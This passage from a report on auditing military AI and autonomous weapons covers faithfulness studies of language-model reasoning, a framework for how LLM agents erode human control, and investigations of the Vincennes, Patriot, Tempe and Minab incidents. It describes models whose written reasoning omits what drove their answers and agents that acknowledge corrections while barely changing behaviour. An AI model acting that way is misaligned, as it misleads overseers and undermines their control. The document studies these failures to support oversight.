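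Barez and colleagues set four conditions for such text to be a faithful explanation:

- Each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would affect the answer.
- The answer depends on the written steps, and not on a cause the text leaves out.
- The text includes every critical cause.
- The steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or law. This condition is less strict, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would contain the bad steps.

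They give the hypothetical example of a driverless car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a fixed sign. If the written reasoning lists no obstacles ahead, engineers will look for a missed detection when the fault is a wrong label.

A common experiment compares a model's answers to the same question with and without a hint. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Its 41,832 runs covered 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, and the hint changed the answer in 10,276 of them.

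The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. The rate also varied by type of hint, and across all the models it was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a log that keeps only the answer would lose most of the acknowledgements.

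These rates are less exact than they look. When Young had three methods classify the same 10,276 cases, the overall results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint experiments can exaggerate the problem. But researchers have also found the problem without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model could answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The paper adds cases in which nobody could have predicted the model's action from its reasoning.

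Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, intervened on the reasoning itself. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the text determines the answer, the error should carry through. They analysed 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model:

| Type of question | Model's normal accuracy | Continuations in which the error carried through |
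|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On easy questions, the model mostly reached the right answer regardless of the altered step. The researchers altered steps differently for mathematics than for the other two types, which could have distorted the comparison. But in a further experiment they changed a number in the reasoning for both school mathematics and a harder arithmetic task, and the rate was 16 times as high on the harder task. If a weapon's language model behaved in the same way, its written reasoning would be weakest as evidence in routine cases, where the target looked obvious. These were small models answering test questions, though, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

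Jia and Mu could also use the network's internal values to predict fairly well whether the model would follow the error, correct it or silently ignore it. But when they shifted those values in the direction their predictions relied on, the behaviour mostly stayed the same. So an investigator who finds an internal value that always accompanies wrong labels has not yet shown that the value causes the wrong labels.

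Written reasoning is still a useful source of leads. If the text mentions a hospital missing from the governor's map, an investigator should look into the discrepancy. Barez and colleagues favour using such text for communication and monitoring, but object to treating it as an explanation without further checks. Of the 1,000 recent papers they surveyed, 21.7% did this, including 14 of the 37 on autonomous robots.

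### What language-model agents add in military systems

An agent built on a language model can interpret an order given in ordinary language, make its own plan, use software tools and work with other agents. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a framework for governing military agents, identifies six ways these abilities can weaken human control. The last column of the table lists suggested records that would help a reviewer detect each one.

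| Failure | What happens | Useful record |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent interprets an order differently from the person who gave it | The order and the plan the agent made from it |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but hardly changes its behaviour | Its movements and sensor use before and after |
| Belief resistance | The agent gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's judgment | Both assessments, with their sources |
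| Commitment irreversibility | Small authorised steps add up to something nobody can undo | A running total of such steps |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date during a long mission | The last update the operator confirmed |
| Cascade severance | One agent's odd behaviour sets off the others until people lose control of the group | Messages between the agents |

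Sahoo finds no equivalent of four of these in traditional automation. The exceptions are commitment irreversibility and state divergence.

Several of the framework's measures do not depend on what the agent writes about itself. Correction absorption, for example, is the actual change in behaviour divided by the intended change. In an invented scenario, an enemy feeds false sensor data to eight surveillance drones, and the commander tells them to ignore the supposed target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, which gives a ratio of 0.4. An auditor who read only the drone's messages would probably think it had obeyed, and would need a log of where its sensors pointed to see the problem.

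The framework scales six such measures from 0 to 1 and takes the lowest as its overall score for human control. If that score is below 0.6, the framework requires a review that reconstructs events from the agents' logs. In the scenario, the overall score falls to 0.58 because the agents' beliefs differ from the operator's. The scaled measure for the drone's weak response is 0.67, so a log of the overall score alone would not show it. Other measures may be hard to compute. To score interpretive divergence, for example, engineers need a number for the distance between what an order meant and what the agent took it to mean.

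### Which evidence can each kind of system supply?

Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, classifies evidence by whether a system can supply it. The classification applies to automated decision systems in general and grew out of work on fraud detection and regulatory compliance, not weapons. Evidence is *fillable* if the system produces it by design, and *partially fillable* if engineers need extra logging or explanation tools to get it. It is *unfillable* if the design makes it impossible to recover, whatever instruments engineers add. It is *opaque* if it exists inside the system but nothing the system produces reveals it.

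Solozobov applies these ratings to six kinds of evidence in four kinds of system:

| Evidence | Fixed rules | Learned model with human review | Learned model with rules | Several AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and context | Fillable | Partially | Partially | Partially |
| Decision logic | Fillable | Fillable | Fillable | Opaque |
| Boundary between outcomes | Fillable | Partially | Fillable | Unfillable |
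| Signs of decision quality | Fillable | Partially | Partially | Opaque |
| Overrides and escalations | Fillable | Partially | Fillable | Unfillable |
| Times and sequence | Partially | Partially | Partially | Partially |
| Share rated fillable | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A governed weapon with a learned classifier most resembles the learned model with rules. That combination scores higher than a learned model with a human reviewer because rules leave a record of explicit thresholds and structured reasons for escalation, whereas a reviewer may record only a yes or no. This supports having a governor even when a person supervises the weapon.

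The zero applies to groups of agents that are based on large general-purpose models and delegate tasks to one another. Simpler agents with fixed tasks may do better. Solozobov proposes that each agent in such a group record its reasons in a structured form, backed by checks that don't depend on the agent's own account.

The ratings are one author's analysis, not based on an experiment, and the share measures only what a design makes available, not whether an organisation keeps it. The "fillable" rating can also be too generous. Solozobov gives it to the decision logic of a learned model because engineers can store the model's weights and reproduce its outputs. But a reviewer who uses those weights to rerun the ambulance decision exactly may still not know whether the classifier relied on the vehicle or the sand.

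### Does an audit need the cause?

In many audits, reviewers arguably don't need to know what happened inside the classifier. It may be enough to know that tests have shown the weapon reliably turns inputs into outputs, and that its settings were correct on the day. For example, a heat map wouldn't help a command investigator find out whether someone loaded an unauthorised threshold.

This reply works well for four of the six review questions. The stored inputs show what the sensors picked up, the settings file shows which rules and settings applied, the approval log shows who gave approval, and the stored outputs show what the weapon did. The reply only partly covers what the software inferred. A reviewer can find out which label the classifier returned and how often such labels were right in tests, but not why it returned that label in this case. Under any approach, reviewers need evidence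 from outside the weapon to establish what was really there.

The detector that had learned file formats passed its original test almost perfectly, so a high test score does not establish that a system works "reliably". Kuturin and colleagues discovered the shortcut without examining the inside of the network, by converting the test images and running the detector again. Testers of a weapon could likewise photograph the same vehicles on sand, grass and tarmac. Input-output testing can therefore reveal a good deal about causes if testers vary the right things, but they have to suspect a shortcut before they can test for it.

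Solozobov also distinguishes replaying a decision from judging whether the process behind it was appropriate. Even if every replay returns 0.93 and the system used the approved threshold of 0.85, a reviewer still has to ask whether the classifier was fit for a road that ambulances use. The reviewer could answer that from test results on similar roads, without knowing how the network works. Engineers who have to repair the classifier need more than test results, because retraining it on extra pictures of ambulances may not help if those pictures also show the vehicles only on tarmac.

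## What have investigations of real incidents gained from recorded data?

Investigators have used stored data to reconstruct several accidents and mistaken attacks. Three of the four cases below are military: the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, and missiles hit a school in Iran in 2026. The fourth, the Tempe crash, is civilian and has a published timeline of how the car's software labelled what it detected. None of these systems was a governed autonomous weapon, so the cases offer only indirect lessons for such weapons.

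### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system, which links a long-range radar to computers and displays, detected the Airbus 47 nautical miles away. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing some 290 people.

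The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared what the crew remembered and reported with data that Aegis had stored on magnetic tape. The tapes held radar tracks, transponder readings and many of the crew's console actions. A transponder is a device on an aircraft that answers radio queries with a code. Only military aircraft answer in the Mode II format, while both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III.

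| | Crew's account | Tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude near missile launch | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,000 to 13,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Transponder | Mode II, code 1100 | Mode III, code 6760 |

The tapes established that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. They also helped to explain one of the crew's errors. An air controller remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. That reading was real, but the aircraft passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell into the sea.

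The military code was harder to explain, because the tapes contain no Mode II reply from the airliner. The sailor who identified aircraft used a separate panel that received replies from a chosen distance. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the panel's distance setting stayed near the airport, where a military plane on the ground could have sent the reply. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far. Aegis stored transponder data by track, and readings from the panel were not always attached to a track, so a reviewer who had only the tapes might have concluded that the sailor imagined the code.

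Accurate data did not prevent the error because the people who decided to fire were not looking at it. The correct altitude appeared on small read-outs at individual consoles, but the large screens in front of the captain could not display it. He was directing the fight with the gunboats, and one of the ship's guns had jammed, so he relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was descending. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the read-out in front of him. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. The engagement had poor live observability, although its retrospective observability was good.

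The tapes did not show why the petty officer reported a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they already expect. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer confused altitude with range, or called out the falling range and his listeners took it for altitude. A recording of his words might have settled this, but the investigators had to rely on what people remembered hearing. The captain, his air-defence adviser and the tactical action officer were among the most important people in the decision, but the investigators could not recover their console actions because nobody could extract data from that part of the display system.

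Senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings. The tapes could not resolve this disagreement, which depends on what the captain would have done without the report.

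Crowe's first public account was wrong on several points. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had said the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The ship's written report, sent more than nine hours after the shootdown, still gave the plane's altitude as 7,800 feet and descending, although the ship's tapes contained the correct figures. Analysts on shore did not receive the tapes until July 6.

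The investigation produced a corrected account and specific proposals for the equipment. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification panel's distance setting follow the selected aircraft. The second proposal addressed a fault that investigators would probably not have found from the crew's testimony alone.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American fighter in separate incidents, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The British aircraft, a Tornado, was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew queried its transponder, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

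The British board of inquiry had the Tornado's accident data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a public summary of the inquiry, does not mention a recording from the Patriot battery, but it credits the US Army with sharing information openly. The board had enough evidence to identify eight groups of contributory factors.

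Classification was one of them. The software recognised missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a fighter descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The software worked as programmed, so an error log might have contained nothing unusual, and an investigator needed the criteria themselves to find the problem.

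The board also found that the rules of engagement, which the crew had followed, were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

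The crew also had little other information to check the label against. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that the weapon selected its own targets. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two transponder modes that could have identified the Tornado. The other mode was working at the battery, but the aircraft did not reply.

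The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault unknown to its crew. It found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission, and it ruled out the navigator having switched it off. The exact fault remained uncertain, but a power failure was the most likely explanation because some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The board recommended more research into how the equipment could fail.

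The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war as a whole. It received briefings on the available data sources, the friendly-fire investigations and the transponder problems. Its full report is classified, but the public summary warns that there is "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". It nevertheless identifies three general weaknesses:

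- The military transponder system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
- Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, but allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in a war in which Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles.

If the software had recognised every real missile but mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false missile labels and nine true ones over the whole war. Almost a third of its missile labels would have been wrong. Even an error rate that looks excellent in tests can make a label unreliable when real targets are rare.

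The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The Tornado case suggests that this would not be enough by itself, because people did decide to fire. They saw the symbol for a missile, had little to compare it with and had learned to trust it. A reviewer with a log of their approval would know that they agreed with the software, but not whether they could realistically have disagreed.

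### The Tempe crash

For the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, investigators had something that the two military inquiries lacked, a detailed log of what the perception software inferred. Uber gave the NTSB the recorded data and a playback of the sensor information. The main steps were these:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
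| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
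| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown |

Without this intermediate data, a reviewer might have mistaken the car's slowing for a weak response to the pedestrian. Its speed fell from 44.8 to 43.2 miles an hour between 4.2 and 1.2 seconds before impact. The planning data shows that the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction.

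The timeline also shows when the car could still have stopped. A rough calculation from the NTSB figures puts the car about 50 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 19.9 metres a second, when the software first labelled the pedestrian a bicycle. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate because of its limits on sudden braking. The car would have covered 25.6 metres in those 1.4 seconds and slowed to 15.0 metres a second. It would then have needed another 15.0² / (2 × 7) = 16.1 metres to stop, for a total of about 42 metres. By the time the software detected the emergency, only about 22 metres remained, less than the car needed just to reach full braking. A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact could therefore have prevented the crash without any change to the braking limits.

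The software delayed its response for one second after detecting the emergency. Uber had added this delay because it was worried that false alarms would cause needless hard braking. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her. Investigators with only a log of brake commands could not have distinguished this design choice from a failure to detect the pedestrian.

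Other records contradicted the operator's account. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes, and phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. Video from inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time it was moving on public roads. Uber could have monitored its operators by reviewing such videos but rarely did, and the NTSB found that the company's inadequate safety culture had contributed to her distraction.

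Because of a short communication delay, the data still left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The published timeline contains no confidence scores, so a reader cannot tell how close the software came to choosing the right label. The videos were also a poor guide to what the operator could have seen. They showed the pedestrian only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than the videos suggested.

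The investigators could check Uber's data on the car's speed and movements against the car's factory-fitted recorders, and the two sets agreed. Those recorders did not store the labels, so the investigators depended on Uber for them.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Reports agree that the strike killed many children, but the totals differ. Erfan's newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) puts the death toll at 150 to 175, including at least 123 children, and identifies the weapons as two Tomahawk cruise missiles.

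US forces were using Maven, a targeting system from Palantir. It supports human targeting decisions, so it is decision-support software and not an autonomous weapon. It is unsettled whether Maven contributed to this strike.

Most public information about the cause comes from press reports based on unnamed officials. Erfan relays a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The newsletter's headline goes further than these findings, in which AI is only one of four factors. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) adds, citing officials involved in the review, that US officials knew within hours that their own military was responsible. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet.

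Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

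The Pentagon has investigated the Iran school strike but does not appear to have published its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described it as in its final stages. US lawmakers demanded the results on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

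The public therefore does not know what Maven recorded, and the press accounts fit several different sequences of events:

- Maven proposed the school as a target from an old image, and an analyst accepted the proposal.
- An analyst took the target from an outdated database, and Maven only displayed it.
- Maven displayed a warning that the information was old, but nobody acted on it.

Outdated intelligence is part of the explanation in all three, but they point to different failures in the software and in human review. To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know who or what first proposed the target, the date of the image, what the analyst's screen showed and how long the analyst spent on it. Software can record all of this. Interviews could help with the last two, but service members who processed many targets in a day may not remember a particular one.

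### Machine records and other evidence

The investigations relied on different kinds of evidence for different findings.

| Case | Machine records | Interviews | Documents, maps and settings | The scene and outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Climb, speed and transponder code | What the crew told one another and why the captain fired | Air corridor and flight schedule | Debris, and news of an overdue flight |
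| Tornado | Probably the aircraft's height and flight path | Probably how the battery's crew made its decision | Broad missile criteria and missing codes | Wreckage, including the ejection seats |
| Tempe | Labels, predicted paths, speed, and the operator's gaze and phone use | The operator's account, which the records contradicted | Rule that erased the tracking history | Visibility at night |
| Minab | None published | Officials' statements to the press | Satellite images, reportedly outdated | The school and the casualties |

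Machine records were most valuable where people had confident but false memories. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the petty officer who reported a descent, but Fogarty's team could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently. They may have heard the report over the ship's voice circuits and come to believe it, which could not have affected the tapes.

Investigators needed settings and design documents to make sense of the records. The Tornado's flight path looks harmless to an investigator who doesn't know the Patriot's criteria. In Tempe, investigators likewise needed to know about the rule that erased the tracking history.

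Investigators relied mainly on interviews to learn why people acted as they did, even when the machine data were excellent. They could learn only from interviews that the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes had trusted his colleagues' reports over the data.

These four cases were not chosen at random, so they cannot show how often recorded data helps investigators. They are well known partly because someone investigated them, and an incident that left no data is less likely to lead to a detailed public report. Even if the three cases with published findings were a random sample and all counted as successes, the true success rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, because 0.37³ is about 0.05.

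No machine record was enough by itself to establish what the weapon had hit. The Vincennes had an almost complete recording of the airliner's flight, yet the ship reported 25 minutes after the missiles struck that it had shot down an F-14. More than seven hours later, a report from the regional command still described the aircraft as a probable F-14, but also relayed news from outside the ship that Iran Air Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai.

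## Who can inspect the record, and does it settle responsibility?

The NTSB could publish its timeline of the Tempe crash because Uber handed over the data and the agency was free to release it. When a military weapon kills civilians, the state that fired it usually holds the record, runs the investigation and decides what to publish. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that states choose for themselves what evidence to gather and how much proof they need. States have no duty to share the details of this process and rarely do.

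### Auditors inside the military

Operators are closest to an engagement, but they usually see only the live display. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that operators find AI targeting hard to understand or audit. In one of their examples, a weapon selects a target from faulty sensor data and the operator cannot override it in time. After a strike the operator is a witness and perhaps a suspect, which is a good reason for someone else to hold the stored log. An operator who faces charges will still need a copy to prepare a defence.

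Commanders can usually obtain the log, the settings and the mission orders. Some militaries assess the results after every use of force, and these assessments can lead to prosecutions or compensation. But the commander may have approved the threshold or the search area, and so may be assessing their own decision.

Military lawyers can normally read the weapons review and the orders. Proprietary software is a bigger obstacle for them than secrecy, because a supplier may provide test reports without the code or the training images. Bo and colleagues suggest that weapons reviews should assess how opaque a system is. A lawyer could then raise the problem while the military can still refuse to buy the system.

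Testing bodies have an advantage over the other auditors because they can run the weapon in conditions they choose, but they need money and staff to do it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. The same article describes a Senate committee's proposal to make that office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as anticipated.

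### Congress and the courts

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, requires the US Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09. The notice must explain the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and give the waiver's expected duration. The requirement also covers any successor directive, so it would still apply after the Pentagon issues the update that the White House ordered in June.

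Under this law, legislators learn about an approval process, not about a strike. The military could waive the senior review, field the weapon and use it before the 30 days run out. The law requires no notice when a weapon passes the review normally. The Secretary may also put details in a classified annex. The directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones, as Human Rights Watch points out in its review of the 2023 text. However, Section 1061 now requires the Pentagon's reports to Congress on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons to cover legal reviews.

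Other proposals cover the record itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would require weapons to keep records of target selection data and logic, and would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate bill, S. 4682, as published by govinfo, adds operators' actions and calls for records "sufficient to enable post-engagement review". This standard is useful because it defines a record by its purpose, so a contractor could hardly meet it with a log that omits the threshold. Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* in late October that Congress was still considering safeguards while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was trying to speed up the adoption of drones and AI.

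A national court may be able to order a defence ministry to produce a log, but governments often resist on national security grounds, and the victims' lawyers and experts may lack the clearance to read it. International courts and fact-finding missions depend on the state's willingness to cooperate. Bo and colleagues give one exception, for investigators acting under a binding UN Security Council decision. Any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States, Russia and China, can veto such a decision.

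### Other states, victims and the public

Under the Geneva Conventions, another state can prosecute a grave breach whatever the suspect's nationality, but that authority does not give its courts access to a foreign military's computers.

A state that buys an autonomous weapon may have trouble auditing its own strikes. The US directive allows foreign sales under existing rules on technology security and foreign disclosure, and these rules could allow a buyer to use a weapon but not to examine its software. A buyer whose weapon hit an ambulance might have to ask the exporting government and the manufacturer to interpret the log. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect export controls, which already cover some AI hardware, to extend to software and algorithms. Allies can still agree to share information, as the US Army did with the British inquiry into the Tornado.

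Victims have evidence that the military may lack, such as wreckage, hospital records and the names of the dead. Some states have permanent channels for civilians to report harm. In the United States, officials open an investigation only if they first judge a report credible. The people reporting harm may not know what kind of weapon hit them.

The public cannot find out which weapons went through the Pentagon's senior review, let alone read a log. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that officials stopped answering the question after the 2023 update. They would not comment on "any particular weapon system" and gave no explicit reason.

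Bo and colleagues report that internal investigations have reached different conclusions from outside reports of the same incidents. Critics blame missing recordings and a bias toward military over civilian sources. Better logs would help fill the gaps, but they could make the bias worse if investigators trusted a logged classification such as "military vehicle, 0.93" over the account of a nurse who was there.

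### Audit asymmetry

Sometimes the military cannot fully read the record either. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* calls one cause of this "audit asymmetry". A military that relies on a commercial model may know its behaviour only through the supplier's documents and a remote interface, and so may be unable to reconstruct why the model suppressed, altered or refused an output. Ordinary product updates and usage rules can cause this problem without any bad intent. The paper's background is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which treated the company as a supply-chain risk after they disagreed over limits on the use of its models.

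Suppose a supplier's model processes a picture of an ambulance and returns nothing. The model may have failed to detect the ambulance, or it may have detected it and a safety filter removed the answer. If the military receives the same blank result in both cases, it cannot tell from its log which one occurred.

The proposed remedy is "audit sovereignty", meaning that the state controls the logging. State-owned software sits between the model and any action, and records the model's version, the prompts, the rules that applied and what people did. It also converts every supplier's output into a common format, so the military can change suppliers and keep continuous records.

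The proposal is conceptual and untested, but most of it is sensible. However, a recorder outside the model captures a blank result without the reason for it. The contract would have to require a code that distinguishes "nothing detected" from "answer withheld", or give investigators access to the model after an incident. State ownership also gives outsiders no more access, because it moves the record from a company to a government, which has more legal grounds for keeping it secret.

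### Committing to a record without revealing it

A state can keep a record secret and still make it nearly impossible to alter unnoticed. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposes a way to do this. Their treaty would ban weapons that select and engage targets autonomously, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming projectiles. Remotely controlled weapons would stay legal, but a software change could make one autonomous, and inspectors could not realistically prove that no such software existed. Gubrud and Altmann therefore wanted to verify, after an attack, that a person had controlled it.

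The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and identity codes for the operator and the commander. The codes might be in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. The state keeps the part of the record that runs up to and includes the commands to select and engage the target.
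3. A "glass box" at the console stores a hash of that record and the time of the command. The name means that the device's hardware and software are public, and has nothing to do with the norm-checking method described earlier.
4. A similar box on the weapon stores the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. It also receives the console's hash by radio.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes and times into a repository.
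6. If there is enough evidence to suspect illegal autonomous operation, the organisation asks the state for the record of that engagement. The state reveals the relevant details to an inquiry.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. If r is the record and H the hash function, the state hands over

c = H(r)

and keeps r. When it later produces a record r′, the inspectors check whether H(r′) = c. The state cannot substitute a different record, and the inspectors learn nothing about the contents until the state discloses them.

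The timestamps provide a further check. If the weapon fired at 14:02:11 and the console's command is timestamped 14:02:13, the command cannot have caused the shot.

Gubrud and Altmann call this a conceptual sketch, and it needs some repairs. They want the state to reveal only selected details, but a single hash covers the whole record, so inspectors would need all of it to do the check. The usual solution is to divide the record into parts r₁ to rₙ, give each part its own random number s, and compute

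hᵢ = H(sᵢ, rᵢ)

c = H(h₁, h₂, ..., hₙ)

The state can then reveal one part and its random number, while giving only the hashes of the other parts. Without the random numbers, anyone could guess a hidden part by hashing "approved" and "not approved" and seeing which result matched.

Gubrud and Altmann also expect a thief who broke into the repository to find only "strings of gibberish". But the repository would also contain times, which an enemy could use to count a state's engagements and see when they happened, so states would probably want to encrypt the times too.

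### A state that withholds or fabricates records

The scheme works best against a state that edits its record after an accusation, because the hash will not match. It works less well against a state that refuses to produce the record or reports that a fire destroyed it. The inspectors would know that a record existed and when the state made it, but not what it contained. The treaty would therefore need a rule on what follows from a refusal. For example, the inquiry could presume that the weapon was operating illegally unless the state proved otherwise. That seems fair when the state had promised to keep the record, although it would sometimes penalise a state that lost its record by accident.

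A state that fabricates the record before the box computes the hash is harder to catch. Suppose software chooses every target and a soldier presses a button each time a light comes on. The video would show the soldier's hands on the controls, the identity codes would be genuine, and the command would come before the shot. Inspectors would have an intact record that appeared to show human control, even though the soldier had decided nothing. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove a command was a particular person's action, and aim only for evidence that is hard to forge.

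A state could also use a weapon it never registered, which would leave no hash in the repository. If investigators found a drone's wreckage and the repository had no entry for that time, the missing entry would be evidence, but they would still have to prove whose drone it was.

The same method could protect the decision records of a governed autonomous weapon, using the score, threshold and rule results instead of the operator's video. Gubrud and Altmann did not intend this use, since they want to ban most such weapons. No treaty organisation exists to hold the hashes, and Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations in November 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

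### From a cause to a guilty person

Suppose an honest state gives a court the complete record of version one of the ambulance strike. The score was 0.78. The military had approved a threshold of 0.85, but a named officer loaded a threshold of 0.70 instead. Replay confirms that the strike would not have gone ahead at the approved setting. The court now knows that this officer's setting was a cause of the strike, but not whether the officer committed a crime.

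A war crime has a material element, the prohibited conduct, and a mental element, what the person intended or knew. Bo and colleagues explain that the main treaties differ on the mental element. The table applies their analysis to the officer.

| State of mind | How the threshold became 0.70 | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The officer wanted the weapon to hit ambulances | War crime | War crime |
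| Indirect intent | The officer was practically certain that it would | War crime | War crime |
| Recklessness | The officer saw the risk and took it anyway | Probably a war crime, but disputed | Probably not, but disputed |
| Negligence | The officer copied an old settings file without checking it | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |
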